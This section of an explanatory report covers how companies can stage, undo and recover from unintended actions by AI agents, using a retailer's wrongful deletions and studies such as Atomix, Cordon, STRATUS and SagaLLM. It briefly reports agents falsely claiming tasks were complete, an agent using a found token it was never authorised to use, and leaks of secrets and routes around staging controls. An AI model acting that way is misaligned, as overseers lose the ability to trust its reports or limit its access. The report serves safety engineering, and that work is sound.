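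Restoring an agent's long-term memory has the same limit. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a new version of the whole memory after every change, so that a user can ask in plain language to go back to an earlier one. This could remove a false statement planted by an attacker, but it wouldn't reverse anything the agent had done because of that statement. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed agents that keep information between sessions and found that rollback was the rarest of the capabilities it examined. Undoing effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion, was rarer still.

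An agent also needs a signal that it should go back. In AgentRewind's tests, a program checked each submission and reported the first missed requirement to the agent. The retailer's agent has no such program, and all 600 deletions returned a success message, so it would have had no reason to rewind.

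## Undoing work that spans several services

Restoring the 30 wrongly deleted customer records repairs only the retailer's own database. The two wrong refunds went through a payment company, and the 30 wrong notices are in customers' inboxes.

A database can cancel its own changes because it keeps the old values and controls who sees the new ones. It doesn't control the payment company's accounts, and the retailer can't delete an email once the recipient's mail provider has accepted it.

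### Atomicity and isolation

A database transaction has two properties that are hard to keep once work leaves the database. Atomicity means that either all of the transaction's changes take effect or none do. Isolation means that transactions running at the same time don't interfere, so the result is the same as if they had run one after another. Suppose a program moves an order from a duplicate record to the one the retailer is keeping, then deletes the duplicate. Atomicity ensures that a crash can't leave the order moved but the duplicate still in place, and isolation keeps the billing program from reading the data between the two steps.

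Two-phase commit can make changes across several services atomic. A coordinator first asks each service to prepare its change and guarantee that it can complete it. If all of them agree, it tells them to go ahead. Otherwise, it tells them to cancel. Each service has to keep its part reserved until it gets an answer, which could take a long time if the coordinator fails. A more basic problem is that every service must support the procedure, and Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that ordinary web interfaces and mail servers don't.

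*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) adapts atomicity and isolation to agents. Atomicity here means that an agent's effects become visible only after all the required steps and checks have succeeded. If something fails, the system rolls back or compensates for the recoverable effects, which don't include sent emails. Isolation is harder for agents than for ordinary programs because an agent discovers what data it needs as it works, so nobody can list the possible conflicts in advance. Agents can also interfere with each other through shared notes or a shared budget for tool calls. Sun and colleagues built their system for data analysis, so it provides little evidence about payments or messages.

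### Sagas

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a weaker arrangement that works without two-phase commit. A saga is a sequence of local transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately in its own system. Each Tᵢ has a compensating action, Cᵢ. If the fourth transaction fails, the full sequence is:

*T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄ (fails), C₃, C₂, C₁*

T₄ needs no compensation, because its own system has already cancelled it. For one duplicate customer with a repeated charge, the retailer's saga might look like this:

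| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mark the record as deleted | Clear the mark |
| 2 | Refund the repeated charge | Charge the customer again |
| 3 | Email a notice | Email a correction |

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent moves an order to another record and then deletes the original record, someone has to restore that record before the order can go back to it.

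Sagas give up isolation. Between step 1 and its compensation, an employee might see that the customer is missing and create a new record.

For the retailer, the bigger limitation is that a saga starts its compensating actions only when a step fails. All 1,212 of the agent's writes succeeded, so nothing would have triggered them. Staff could still have applied the list of compensating actions to the 30 wrong deletions, but only after someone noticed that the results were wrong.

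### Reserving first and sending last

Another method, try-confirm-cancel, postpones the final step in each service. "Try" reserves what the task needs, "confirm" makes the reservation final, and "cancel" releases it. For example, an agent booking a trip can hold a hotel room while it looks for a flight. If there is no flight, it cancels the hold before anyone has paid, so nobody needs a refund. The hotel has to offer all three operations, though, and it can't sell the room to anyone else during the hold. Holds usually expire, so a slow agent may confirm the flight and then find that the room is gone.

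Email has no "try" operation, but the retailer can get a similar result by keeping each message in an outbox, a table of unsent messages. Irreversible steps can then come last, after every step that might fail or need compensation.

Putting the irreversible step last is simple when there is only one, but when there are several, only one of them can come last. If one message goes out and the next keeps failing, no software outside the services can guarantee that both go out or neither does. Mohammadi and colleagues' system, Atomix, retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which messages went out and which didn't.

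The retailer should issue its refunds before it sends its notices. The payment company may reject a refund, but the email service can usually send a notice later, and the delay does little harm. The retailer can then also tell the customer truthfully in the notice whether they got a refund.

### The clean-up in stages

With these methods, the clean-up could run as follows:

1. In one database transaction, the retailer's software marks the 600 records as deleted, adds 12 refunds to a table of pending refunds, and puts 600 notices in the outbox. All of these are rows in the retailer's own database, so they take effect together or not at all.
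2. The software checks that every marked record has a match that stays, and that each pending refund corresponds to a charge that really appears twice. An employee then compares a sample of the records.
3. If a check fails, another transaction clears the marks and deletes the pending refunds and notices.
4. If the checks succeed, the software sends the refunds to the payment company and waits for its answers. Then it sends the notices.

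Atomicity ends at step 4. The table compares a mistake found before that point with one found six hours after it:

| | Before release | Six hours after release |
|---|---|---|
| 30 wrong deletions | Clear the marks | Clear the marks and merge the 8 records that staff re-created |
| 2 wrong refunds | Delete two rows | Reclaim the money or write it off |
| 30 wrong notices | Delete 30 rows | Send 30 corrections |

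Before release, nobody outside the company has received anything, and the repair takes a few database commands. After release, the retailer has to ask two customers to return money they may have spent, and a bank may decline a new charge. If both refunds were within the $50 limit, writing them off would cost at most $100, probably less than the staff time needed to reclaim them. The notices are harder to put right because a correction doesn't remove the first message, and a customer who has read that her record is gone may already have switched to another retailer.

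### Keeping an accurate list of what to compensate

Compensation requires a reliable record of what an agent has done, and the model's own account isn't reliable enough. In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) gave four models scheduling problems and then changed the circumstances partway through. In one problem, Pat, a driver, has to collect wedding guests from an airport, and at one o'clock an accident triples the travel times. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat setting out for the airport just after one, although in the original schedule he had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that made this kind of mistake with bookings might cancel the wrong ones or miss some that it had made.

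SagaLLM therefore keeps the record outside the conversation. For each operation, it stores the inputs, the outputs, the model's stated reasons, the compensating action and any information that action needs, such as a confirmation number. It also keeps a graph of which operations depend on which others, and under what conditions. When something fails, the software uses the graph to work out which completed steps to compensate. Separate model calls, each with a short context, check the plan against its constraints.

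Chang and Geng illustrate this with a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget. The system books a flight, a Berlin hotel, a train, a Cologne hotel and a flight home, in that order. If the Cologne hotel is full, a plain saga would cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, and pay any fees. A model then revises the affected part of the plan, and the user approves it before booking starts again.

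The experiments used only scheduling problems, two versions each of a wedding and a Thanksgiving dinner. They involved no actual bookings, so they didn't test what happens when an airline keeps a fee or refuses a cancellation. Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they compare individual schedules instead of measuring success rates over many runs.

Kang and colleagues tested a simplified system based on SagaLLM's register of compensating actions, using the same customer service simulation they used for POLAR. Compared with no safeguard, four of the six models scored higher with the system on airline tasks, but five of the six scored lower on shop tasks. As with POLAR, the scores don't show whether the compensating actions would have worked.

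### Repairs that must not make things worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, deal with agents that repair faults in cloud systems, the groups of networked machines behind most large websites. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, a third tries a repair and a fourth, the undo agent, reverses the repair if it doesn't help. The rule for keeping a repair, called transactional non-regression, depends on a measure of how bad the system's state *s* is:

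*μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|*

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service commitments (such as a maximum response time) and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive numbers, and a complete outage has infinite severity. Each repair then goes through three steps:

1. The repair agent saves the current state, *s_pre*.
2. It runs up to *K* commands, which lead to a new state, *s_post*. In the experiments, *K* was 20.
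3. It keeps the result if the system hasn't crashed and *μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s_pre)*. Otherwise the undo agent restores *s_pre*.

Chen, Pan and colleagues assume that only one agent can change the system at a time, that undo restores the saved state exactly, and that no repair has more than *K* commands. From these assumptions they prove that the severity other agents see never rises above its level when the failure began. This holds because reading changes nothing, a repair that the agent keeps can't raise the severity, and undoing an abandoned repair returns the system to its previous state.

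In one example, a bad software update raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15. In another, a repair raises the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and the agent keeps the repair. The guarantee covers only what other agents see between repairs. Customers also use the system during a repair, so they could be affected while the severity is at 18 or 30. The rule also allows a repair that leaves the severity unchanged.

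To make exact undo possible, STRATUS accepts only commands it knows how to reverse. It rejects destructive commands or replaces them with safer ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. It records each command and the state it affected on a stack, and the undo agent works back from the most recent entry. This suits Kubernetes, a cloud platform where engineers describe the state they want and software changes the system to match. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo remains difficult when applications keep their own data or deal with outside services. Sending an email would violate the second assumption, so the proof would no longer hold.

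STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as the best competing agents on two sets of simulated cloud failures, with each of three models. Its developers largely credit its ability to undo a failed repair and try another. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on these systems, notes that the evidence for practices like this comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

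The retailer couldn't use the severity formula unchanged. Deleting thirty customer records triggers no alert, breaks no service commitment and leaves every machine healthy, so *μ* stays the same and the agent doesn't undo the deletions. A more useful measure might count orders that no longer have a customer record, though this would again miss customers without orders.

### Deciding when an effect becomes permanent

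Most agent software treats an action as final when the tool returns a result. Atomix separates running a tool from accepting its effects. Each tool gets an adapter, a small piece of code that names the resources a call reads or changes and says what kind of effect it has. Atomix then handles the call accordingly:

- It runs a reversible action, such as a refundable booking, immediately and compensates for it if the transaction fails.
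- It delays an action it can buffer, such as writing a local file, until the transaction commits.
- It holds back an irreversible action, such as an email, and tells the agent that the action is in a queue.

When all the calls in a transaction have finished, the software that coordinates the agents "seals" it, after which nobody can add anything to it. Atomix must then establish that no earlier work on the same data is still under way. It does this with a progress frontier. Every transaction *T* has a number, *e(T)*, and later transactions have higher numbers. Every resource *r* has a frontier. A sealed transaction can commit only if

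*frontier(r) ≥ e(T)* for every resource *r* that *T* reads or changes.

The coordinating software may raise *frontier(r)* to a number only when every transaction with a lower number that touches *r* has committed or aborted.

Suppose transaction 40 is changing the telephone number of customer C-2085, and the clean-up, transaction 41, has read the same record. The frontier for C-2085 stays at 40 until transaction 40 finishes, so the clean-up has to wait. When transaction 40 commits, the frontier rises to 41, but the data the clean-up read is now out of date, so Atomix aborts the clean-up and retries it with the new data. Work on other customers doesn't have to wait.

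Mohammadi and colleagues tested four agents competing over the same orders and found no conflicting changes with Atomix. When the software locked a record only during each call, about five conflicts occurred per run, because another agent could change the record while the first was still planning. Locking everything for the whole task also prevented conflicts, but agents waited 112 milliseconds on average.

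The table compares Atomix with four alternatives in three other tests. The first column shows how often GPT-4.1 completed simulated shop tasks with nothing left to clean up, when each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. In the email test, transactions failed for five reasons, 100 times each, and the researchers counted messages that went out anyway. The combined test had four agents, contested orders, faults and an irreversible confirmation.

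| Method | Shop tasks completed cleanly | Invalid emails released, of 500 | Clean runs in the combined test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 | 65% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 3% | 0 | 63% |
| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the steps | 53% | 200 | 25% |
| Saga | 7% | 400 | 24% |
| No transaction | 0% | 500 | 17% |

Every method delivered all 500 valid emails, so Atomix didn't get its zero by blocking everything. With 500 trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. The saga did badly because it sent the email first and had no way to compensate for it.

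Of these five methods, only Atomix did well in all three tests, but it wasn't clearly ahead in any of them. The 57% and 53% in the first column are 17 and 16 tasks out of 30, which is effectively a tie. Even without faults, the agent completed only six of ten tasks, so many of its failures probably had nothing to do with recovery. Try-confirm-cancel matched Atomix on emails when the researchers wrote all three operations for the email tool, but this took about 50 lines of code, compared with 17 for Atomix. The researchers also wrote the competing methods themselves, and a mature commercial product might do better.

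### Checking the whole task before anything leaves

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, are concerned with harm that no single call reveals. In their example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an access key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step is normal for the job, but together they may publish the key. Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction with three phases:

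1. *Prepare.* The agent changes a separate copy of the local data, and its outgoing messages go into an outbox. Cordon keeps a graph that shows which results influenced which changes and messages.
2. *Validate.* Cordon checks the graph, the changes, the messages and the agent's authority together.
3. *Commit or abort.* Cordon either applies the changes and sends the messages, or discards both.

The condition for committing a transaction *T* is:

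*commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)*

*E* stands for the external effects, and *W* and *D* for the local writes and deletions. *Cₜ* combines the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy at time *t*. In words, a task can commit only if it satisfies the current constraints, it has not yet sent any messages and its local changes can still be undone.

The constraints in force at the time of the commit apply, so withdrawing a permission before then has an effect even if the agent has already finished its work. Human approval covers only one action and one recipient, for a limited time.

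Chen, Dong and colleagues built 45 risky tasks, including hidden changes to sensitive files, leaks of derived secrets and mass deletions. An unprotected agent caused harm in all 45. Versions of existing defences prevented the harm in 14 tasks, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26, while Cordon prevented it in all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the kind of risk Cordon is meant to catch, and they modelled the existing defences instead of testing complete products, so Cordon's advantage could be smaller on other tasks. On ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

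The mass deletions are the most relevant cases for the retailer. Each command stayed within a folder where the agent was allowed to work, but the number of deletions exceeded a limit in Cordon's policy. A similar limit would have stopped the clean-up at the validation stage, though the manager might well have approved all 600.

### Where staging and compensation can fail

Like permission checks, staging works only if the agent has no other route to the service. Atomix controls only calls that go through its adapters. Cordon either blocks tools whose effects it can't observe or records that they fall outside its protection. Neither study tests an agent that finds another route.

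Mohammadi and colleagues tested mistakes in the adapters, with 200 trials for each kind. When an adapter listed too few of the resources that a call touched, there were 66 conflicting changes. When it misclassified an irreversible action, 17 messages went out that shouldn't have. Listing too many resources caused only extra waiting, so that is the safer choice when engineers are unsure. The retailer's staff would also have to make their edits through Atomix, because the frontier won't reflect direct changes to the database, such as the 400 that employees made during the clean-up.

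Compensating actions can fail, and other people can refuse them. STRATUS largely avoids this by rejecting actions it can't reverse, but a support agent has to send emails, which can't be reversed. SagaLLM's design includes cancellation fees, though its experiments don't. Mohammadi and colleagues tested the problem most directly by making compensations fail on purpose. At the highest failure rate, 43 of 600 transactions left effects that weren't undone, and Atomix reported all 43. In a similar test with the reporting switched off, the software wrongly described 36 of 600 transactions as clean. Staff can use an accurate report to find what needs repair, but they still have to repair it. The test doesn't cover compensations that run successfully but do the wrong thing, such as charging the father for the son's refund.

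*Always-On Agents* found that researchers often describe ways to roll back but almost never measure how well an agent recovers. *UndoBench*, published in October 2026, is one attempt to measure recovery. It combines 36 business workflows with 36 faults to test whether an agent that can complete a task can also recover when something fails partway through.

The studies also measure delay, mostly delay caused by software. Atomix adds less than 10 microseconds to each step. Cordon raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the tests approved every request. When they rejected risky requests, the average was 23.6 seconds because those tasks ended early. Waiting for an employee to read the list can add hours, and the retailer then has to check again for records that have changed. The agent may also be unable to continue during the wait. For example, it can't put a refund's reference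 number in a notice while the refund is still in the queue.

Waiting work can also delay other work. Only one STRATUS agent can change the system at a time. In Atomix, an agent that hangs can block later transactions on the same records until a time limit expires. When the researchers stopped the frontier from advancing, all 200 test transactions were stuck.

Validation may also approve a mistaken plan like the retailer's. On its own, Atomix doesn't check whether a change makes sense. It allowed all 22 attempts to commit something invalid, then blocked all of them once the researchers had added a check for that purpose. Cordon's 45 tasks all break a security rule in some way. None of the four studies tests a plan that follows every rule but rests on a wrong idea of what a duplicate is.

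Staging could still have helped here because it adds a delay. Suppose the retailer had marked the records in the morning and scheduled the refunds and notices for the next day. Staff found the mistake after six hours, so they could have cancelled everything in the outbox before any of it went out. The 30 customers would still have been missing from the live records that day, and at least eight of them would still have had reason to complain. Some of those eight may have complained only because they had received a notice. In that case, delaying the notices would have delayed the discovery, and the retailer would have needed another way to find the missing customers before the next morning.

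## Recovering after an unintended action

The retailer's staff notice the missing customers at five in the afternoon, six hours after the agent's first deletion. They don't yet know how many deletions were wrong, what else the agent has changed or whether it is still running. A sensible order of work is:

1. Stop the agent and revoke its credentials.
2. Save the logs and a copy of the data as it is now.
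3. Establish what changed from the records of the services that the agent called.
4. Find the people and programs that have relied on the changes.
5. Choose restoration, compensation or disclosure for each effect.
6. Check the repairs.
7. Give the agent its access back in stages.

The order matters most at the start, because a running agent can add to the damage and a hasty repair can overwrite the evidence.

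### Stopping the agent

Ending the agent's process doesn't stop everything it has started. Messages may be waiting in the outbox, sub-agents may still be running, and the agent's tokens still work. Staff should also pause the outbox and disable the agent's account at every service. In PostgreSQL, taking away an account's right to log in doesn't close connections that are already open, so the administrator has to end those separately. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a revoked token until it expires.

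NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the programme of a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, summarises two talks relevant to this step. A speaker from the security company Zenity argued that containing an agent means restricting what it is authorised to do, rather than cutting off part of a network. A speaker from Amazon Web Services said it is difficult to stop an agent in the middle of a task while other systems depend on it. If an agent is stopped after charging a customer but before placing the order, for example, somebody has to finish the job by hand. If the agent is making a series of deletions, however, it is clearly better to stop it at once.

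The retailer could also remove only the agent's write access and let it keep answering questions. This is less disruptive, but it is a poor choice if prompt injection might be the cause, because the agent could still disclose data.

Finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, according to the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel advises organisations to write a short-term containment plan, before deployment, for what to do with the system in the meantime. The retailer's plan might name the person who can switch the agent off and the employees who will answer customers until it returns.

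### Saving the evidence

Staff should copy the damaged database before repairing it, because it contains their 400 later edits and the 8 records they re-created, which no earlier backup has. They should also suspend automatic deletion of old backups and logs, because the investigation may last longer than the retailer normally keeps them.

To understand why the agent acted as it did, investigators need the conversation, the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the exact model version. The speaker from Zenity warned that an investigation fails without records captured before the incident. Rerunning the task later with a newer model or a changed tool may produce different behaviour.

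### Finding what changed and who relied on it

The agent can't give a reliable account of what it did, so staff should compare the harness's log with each service's own records:

| Harness log | Service's record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Change present | The call worked |
| Success | No change | The tool reported wrongly, or someone has since reversed the change |
| Error or timeout | Change present | The call worked, but the reply got lost |
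| No entry | Change present | The agent used another route, or someone else used its account |

Another agent could help compare the 1,212 writes, provided it has read-only access and an employee checks its findings. The comparison shows which calls took effect, but staff still have to decide which 30 of the 600 deletions were wrong.

Finding out who has relied on the changes is harder. Many databases don't log reads by default, so staff may have to list the programs that use the customer table and check when each one last ran. They also have to look for decisions that colleagues made based on the changed data. If an employee cancelled an order because it no longer had a customer attached, restoring the customer won't reinstate the order.

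A repair can also have side effects. If the retailer's website sends a welcome email whenever a row is added to the customer table, restoring 22 customers will send welcome emails to 22 existing customers. Staff should switch off such automatic messages first.

### Choosing a repair for each effect

Restoration is the best choice if staff have the old data and can put it back without erasing later work. Compensation is for effects that have already reached another party, such as the two wrong refunds. Disclosure means telling the people affected, because they need to protect themselves or because nothing else can be done for them.

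One mistake can need more than one of these remedies. A customer whose record has been restored still has an email saying it was deleted. If the notice to the father included details of his son's orders, restoring the son's record doesn't undo that disclosure, so the retailer should tell the son about it. Data protection law may also require a report to the authorities. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires a company to report a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

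As with the original notices, the corrections should go out last, once staff have dealt with the records and refunds.

### Checking the repair and returning access

Someone who didn't do the repair should check it. The customer table had 10,000 records, so it should now hold 9,430 (10,000 − 570), plus any new customers. The total can be correct even when individual records are wrong, so the checker should also open some of the 30 restored records, confirm that their orders are attached, and compare a sample of the 400 edits with the copy saved earlier. The payment company's list of refunds should match the retailer's accounts.

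Before the agent runs again, the retailer has to correct the cause, in this case the definition of a duplicate. If the agent saved "same name and same address" as a rule in its long-term notes, someone has to remove that rule too. The retailer should then give the agent new credentials.

Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* reports that the six security agencies recommend starting agents on lower-risk tasks and giving them more autonomy only as controls mature. The same approach suits an agent that has just caused an incident. The retailer could allow reading and drafting first, then small updates, then refunds, and finally deletions, if at all. If it retires the agent instead, it has to remove all of the agent's access. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, guidance for the Australian government, warns that agents can otherwise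 retain access.

### A refund that timed out

A timeout means only that the harness stopped waiting for an answer. It doesn't show that the call failed. Suppose one of the ten correct refunds, for $40, ended like this:

```
11:42:07  issue_refund  order=8812  amount=40.00
          error: no response after 30 seconds
```

The request may never have reached the payment company. The company may also have paid the refund, with only its reply getting lost, or the request may still be in a queue. The harness's log looks the same in all three cases, but the result of trying again differs:

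| The first request | Total paid after a plain retry | Total paid after a retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|
| Never arrived | $40 | $40 |
| Succeeded, but the reply got lost | $80 | $40 |
| Is still in a queue and later succeeds | $80 | $40 |

The key in the last column is an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. The payment company stores the key when it accepts the first request. If another request arrives with the same key, the company doesn't make a second payment. The harness can therefore retry without knowing which of the three things happened.

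This works only if the payment company supports such keys and still has this one stored. If it keeps keys for 24 hours and an employee retries two days later, the customer may be paid twice. The harness also has to save the key before it sends the first request, or a crash could erase the key.

Without a key, the harness can send the payment company a status query for the refunds on order 8812. If the returned list includes a $40 refund from 11:42, the refund went through and no retry is needed. An empty list doesn't prove that the refund failed, because the request may still be in a queue or the list may be slow to update. If the company guarantees that every request either succeeds or expires within ten minutes, and that its list is current, an empty list at 11:53 shows that a retry is safe. If it guarantees neither, an employee should contact the company. The customer may then have to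 wait a day for her $40, but the retailer avoids paying her twice.

### Evidence-guided recovery

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, turned this kind of reasoning into a program. The program, which they call a controller, keeps a set *B* of all the situations that fit the evidence so far. After it takes an action *a* and receives an answer *o*, the new set is:

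*B′ = { f(s, a) : s ∈ B and obs(s, a) = o }*

Here *f(s, a)* is the situation that action *a* leads to from situation *s*, and *obs(s, a)* is the answer the service would give. The controller drops every situation that would have produced a different answer from the one it received. For the refund, it starts with three possible situations: the refund was already paid, the request is still in a queue, or the request never arrived. An empty list, if it is current, rules out the first. A second empty list after the ten-minute limit rules out the second, and the controller can then retry.

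At each point, the controller can query a service, wait, send or repeat a request, compensate for an earlier step, or hand the task to a person. It refuses any action that would cause a new violation, such as a double payment, in even one remaining situation, however unlikely. It counts a task as complete only if the goal holds in all remaining situations and no request already in transit could change that.

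Zhu and colleagues first compared ways of choosing among the permitted actions in 37 simulated cases. A planner that looked up to six steps ahead completed 28, as did two sets of fixed rules and a method that looked one step ahead. Stopping immediately completed only two. The planner incurred 188 units of simulated fees, compared with 192 for one set of rules, but it took 9.5 seconds of computing time, compared with 0.14 for those rules. Fixed rules therefore seem good enough for cases like these, as long as something blocks unsafe actions.

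In a second experiment, two language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, proposed the actions, and the same safety check blocked unsafe ones. Each model attempted 29 cases twice, once with only the evidence and once with the planner's recommendation as well:

| | Evidence only | Evidence and recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases completed, of 58 | 9 | 30 |
| Actions proposed | 399 | 272 |
| Unsafe proposals blocked | 317 | 123 |
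| False claims that the task was complete | 218 | 76 |

Most of what the models proposed without advice was unsafe, which is a good reason not to let a small model manage its own recovery without such a check. The experiment doesn't show that the models needed a planner, because nobody tried giving them advice from the fixed rules, which had done as well as the planner in the first test.

The simulation also gave the controller information that a real company wouldn't have, including a list of possible outcomes for each future attempt. If the true outcome is missing from that list, the controller's guarantees no longer hold. Zhu and colleagues tested the controller on the same types of task they had used during development, so the results on unfamiliar tasks could be worse.

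### Agents that repeat work after a restore

An agent that goes back to a checkpoint from before a refund may issue the refund again, because its restored conversation doesn't mention the first one. An idempotency key helps only if both requests carry the same key. If the model writes the key itself, it will probably write a different one the second time, because a model doesn't reliably produce the same text twice, even at settings meant to remove randomness. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated bank in *ACRFence*. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. They placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the result shows that duplicate payments can happen, but not how often they do. They also found reports of similar problems for 12 agent frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build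 a harness. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool's effect would happen only once.

An agent restored to an earlier state may still hold a one-time approval that it has already used. The service that accepts the approval should keep its own list of used ones, because checking that an approval is genuine doesn't show whether it has been used.

The remedy is to record irreversible effects where a restore can't erase them. In the design by Zheng and colleagues, a program between the agent and its tools records each irreversible call and its result. After a restore, the program compares every new call with the record. If a call has the same purpose as an earlier one, the program returns the recorded result instead of running the call again. If something important has changed, such as the recipient, the program blocks the call until the change is explicitly approved.

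A language model makes the comparison, so that a repeated payment is recognized even if it has a new reference number. The model could misjudge a call, and Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested the system. For refunds, the retailer could more simply have the harness build the key from the order number and the support ticket. A restored agent would then send the same key again. However, the payment company would also treat a second, legitimate refund on the same ticket as a repeat, so an employee would have to issue it by hand.

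A company shouldn't assume that its agent framework will prevent completed actions from running again after an interruption. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested this by interrupting fixed scripts in five frameworks, and no two behaved alike. LangGraph repeated completed actions after a crash but not after a planned pause. CrewAI repeated them, contrary to its documentation. LlamaIndex Workflows also repeats some work, but its documentation tells developers to prepare for this.

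Khan found a related problem with human approvals. When several processes resumed the same paused task at once, nearly all of them carried out the approved action, and in 36 of 40 test settings every one did. If three of the retailer's servers picked up one approval for a $40 refund, the customer could receive $120. A shared record that let only one process use the approval fixed this. Khan tested particular software versions and doesn't estimate how often such failures happen in practice. The test code wasn't public when the paper came out, so others couldn't yet repeat the tests.

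### How little research covers recovery

*Always-On Agents*, the 2026 survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. Even this figure is generous, because it combines three kinds of rollback. It doesn't measure how many agents in use can recover, though. The survey doesn't claim to cover all the research, and many of the works are about storing and finding information, where the researchers may have had no reason to study undo. Still, the figure suggests that a company looking for a well-tested recovery method will have few to choose from.

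### Whether a permitted action counts as an incident

The retailer also has to decide whether the deletions are a reportable incident. The US Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 defines an incident partly as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". NIST uses this definition in SP 800-61, its guide to incident response.

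In its letter to NIST, Anthropic objects that this wording doesn't fit an agent that harms its user while using access the user gave it. Such an agent arguably has lawful authority. All seven example incidents in the guide begin with "an attacker". *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a roundup of the comments NIST received, reports that Microsoft made the same objection. Anthropic adds that some harms don't fit the three properties either. For example, an agent that works out salaries from documents it is allowed to read hasn't breached confidentiality in the technical sense.

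The objection is more convincing for some cases than for others. Nobody had authorised the PocketOS agent to use the token it found, even though Railway accepted it. At the retailer, one could argue that the manager authorised only the removal of duplicates, not the deletion of the son's record. The second part of the Act's definition also covers violations of security and acceptable-use policies. A company could bring more of its agents' mistakes under that part by writing down what the agents must not do. But every company would write different rules, so their reports would be hard to compare. Anthropic wants NIST to develop a shared vocabulary for such failures but doesn't expect a clear-cut test, because whether an action was a failure often depends on what the user meant.

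If the wording leads companies to report only attacks, nobody outside will hear about cases like the retailer's. NIST's *AI Incident Response*, a set of slides from the May workshop, proposes separate work on attacks and on AI misuse and malfunction. The second part would cover accidents, but it concentrates on national security and public safety, so 30 missing customers would probably fall outside it. Another speaker at the workshop, from Carnegie Mellon University, criticised existing records of AI incidents for relying on second-hand accounts. She recommended a federal database with mandatory disclosure and a confidential way to submit reports.

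Companies can tell others what happened without waiting for a legal definition. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes a formal report to an authority from the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) publicised the gym waiting list case as a warning to others, although no attacker was involved. For its own records, the retailer could log every change the person in charge did not want and sort the entries by severity.

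### Practising the recovery

The cheapest rehearsal is a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. The Amazon speaker at NIST's workshop advised including the engineers who look after the models. A tabletop exercise can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to switch the agent off, but it can't show whether a backup works.

For that, the retailer needs a restore drill on a copy of its database, with test versions of the payment and email services. One employee deletes 570 duplicates and 30 distinct customers, and others make 400 edits. Staff who don't know which 30 customers are missing then try to recover them. The retailer can add deliberate faults:

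- The payment service pays a refund but doesn't reply.
- The harness crashes just after a refund, and someone restores the agent to an earlier checkpoint.
- An administrator revokes the agent's credentials while it is working, and staff record how long it can still write.
- The newest backup turns out to be unreadable.

The results need several measures, because a bad recovery can do well on one of them. The table compares two ways of handling the clean-up, assuming that staff identify all 30 wrong deletions and that the $40 refund had gone through before the timeout:

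| Measure | Full restore and a plain retry | Selective restore and a retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Wrongly deleted records recovered | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Later edits lost | 400 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| Duplicate refunds | 1 | 0 |

Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) proposes measuring incident response by observability, which covers detection and analysis, and controllability, which covers containment and recovery. Time to detection is the only measure of observability in the table, and the hardest to test in a drill, because people who know about the drill look more carefully than usual. The retailer could instead keep a few invented customers in its live customer table, including a father and son with the same name and address. If the agent deleted the father or son as a duplicate, an alert would show staff, perhaps within minutes,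 that its definition of a duplicate was wrong, without waiting for a real customer to complain.

The retailer should repeat the drill whenever it changes the model, the harness or a connected service. Khan notes that two faults in how LangGraph resumes work affected some releases but not a later one, so a test of last year's version is weak evidence about the version now in use.
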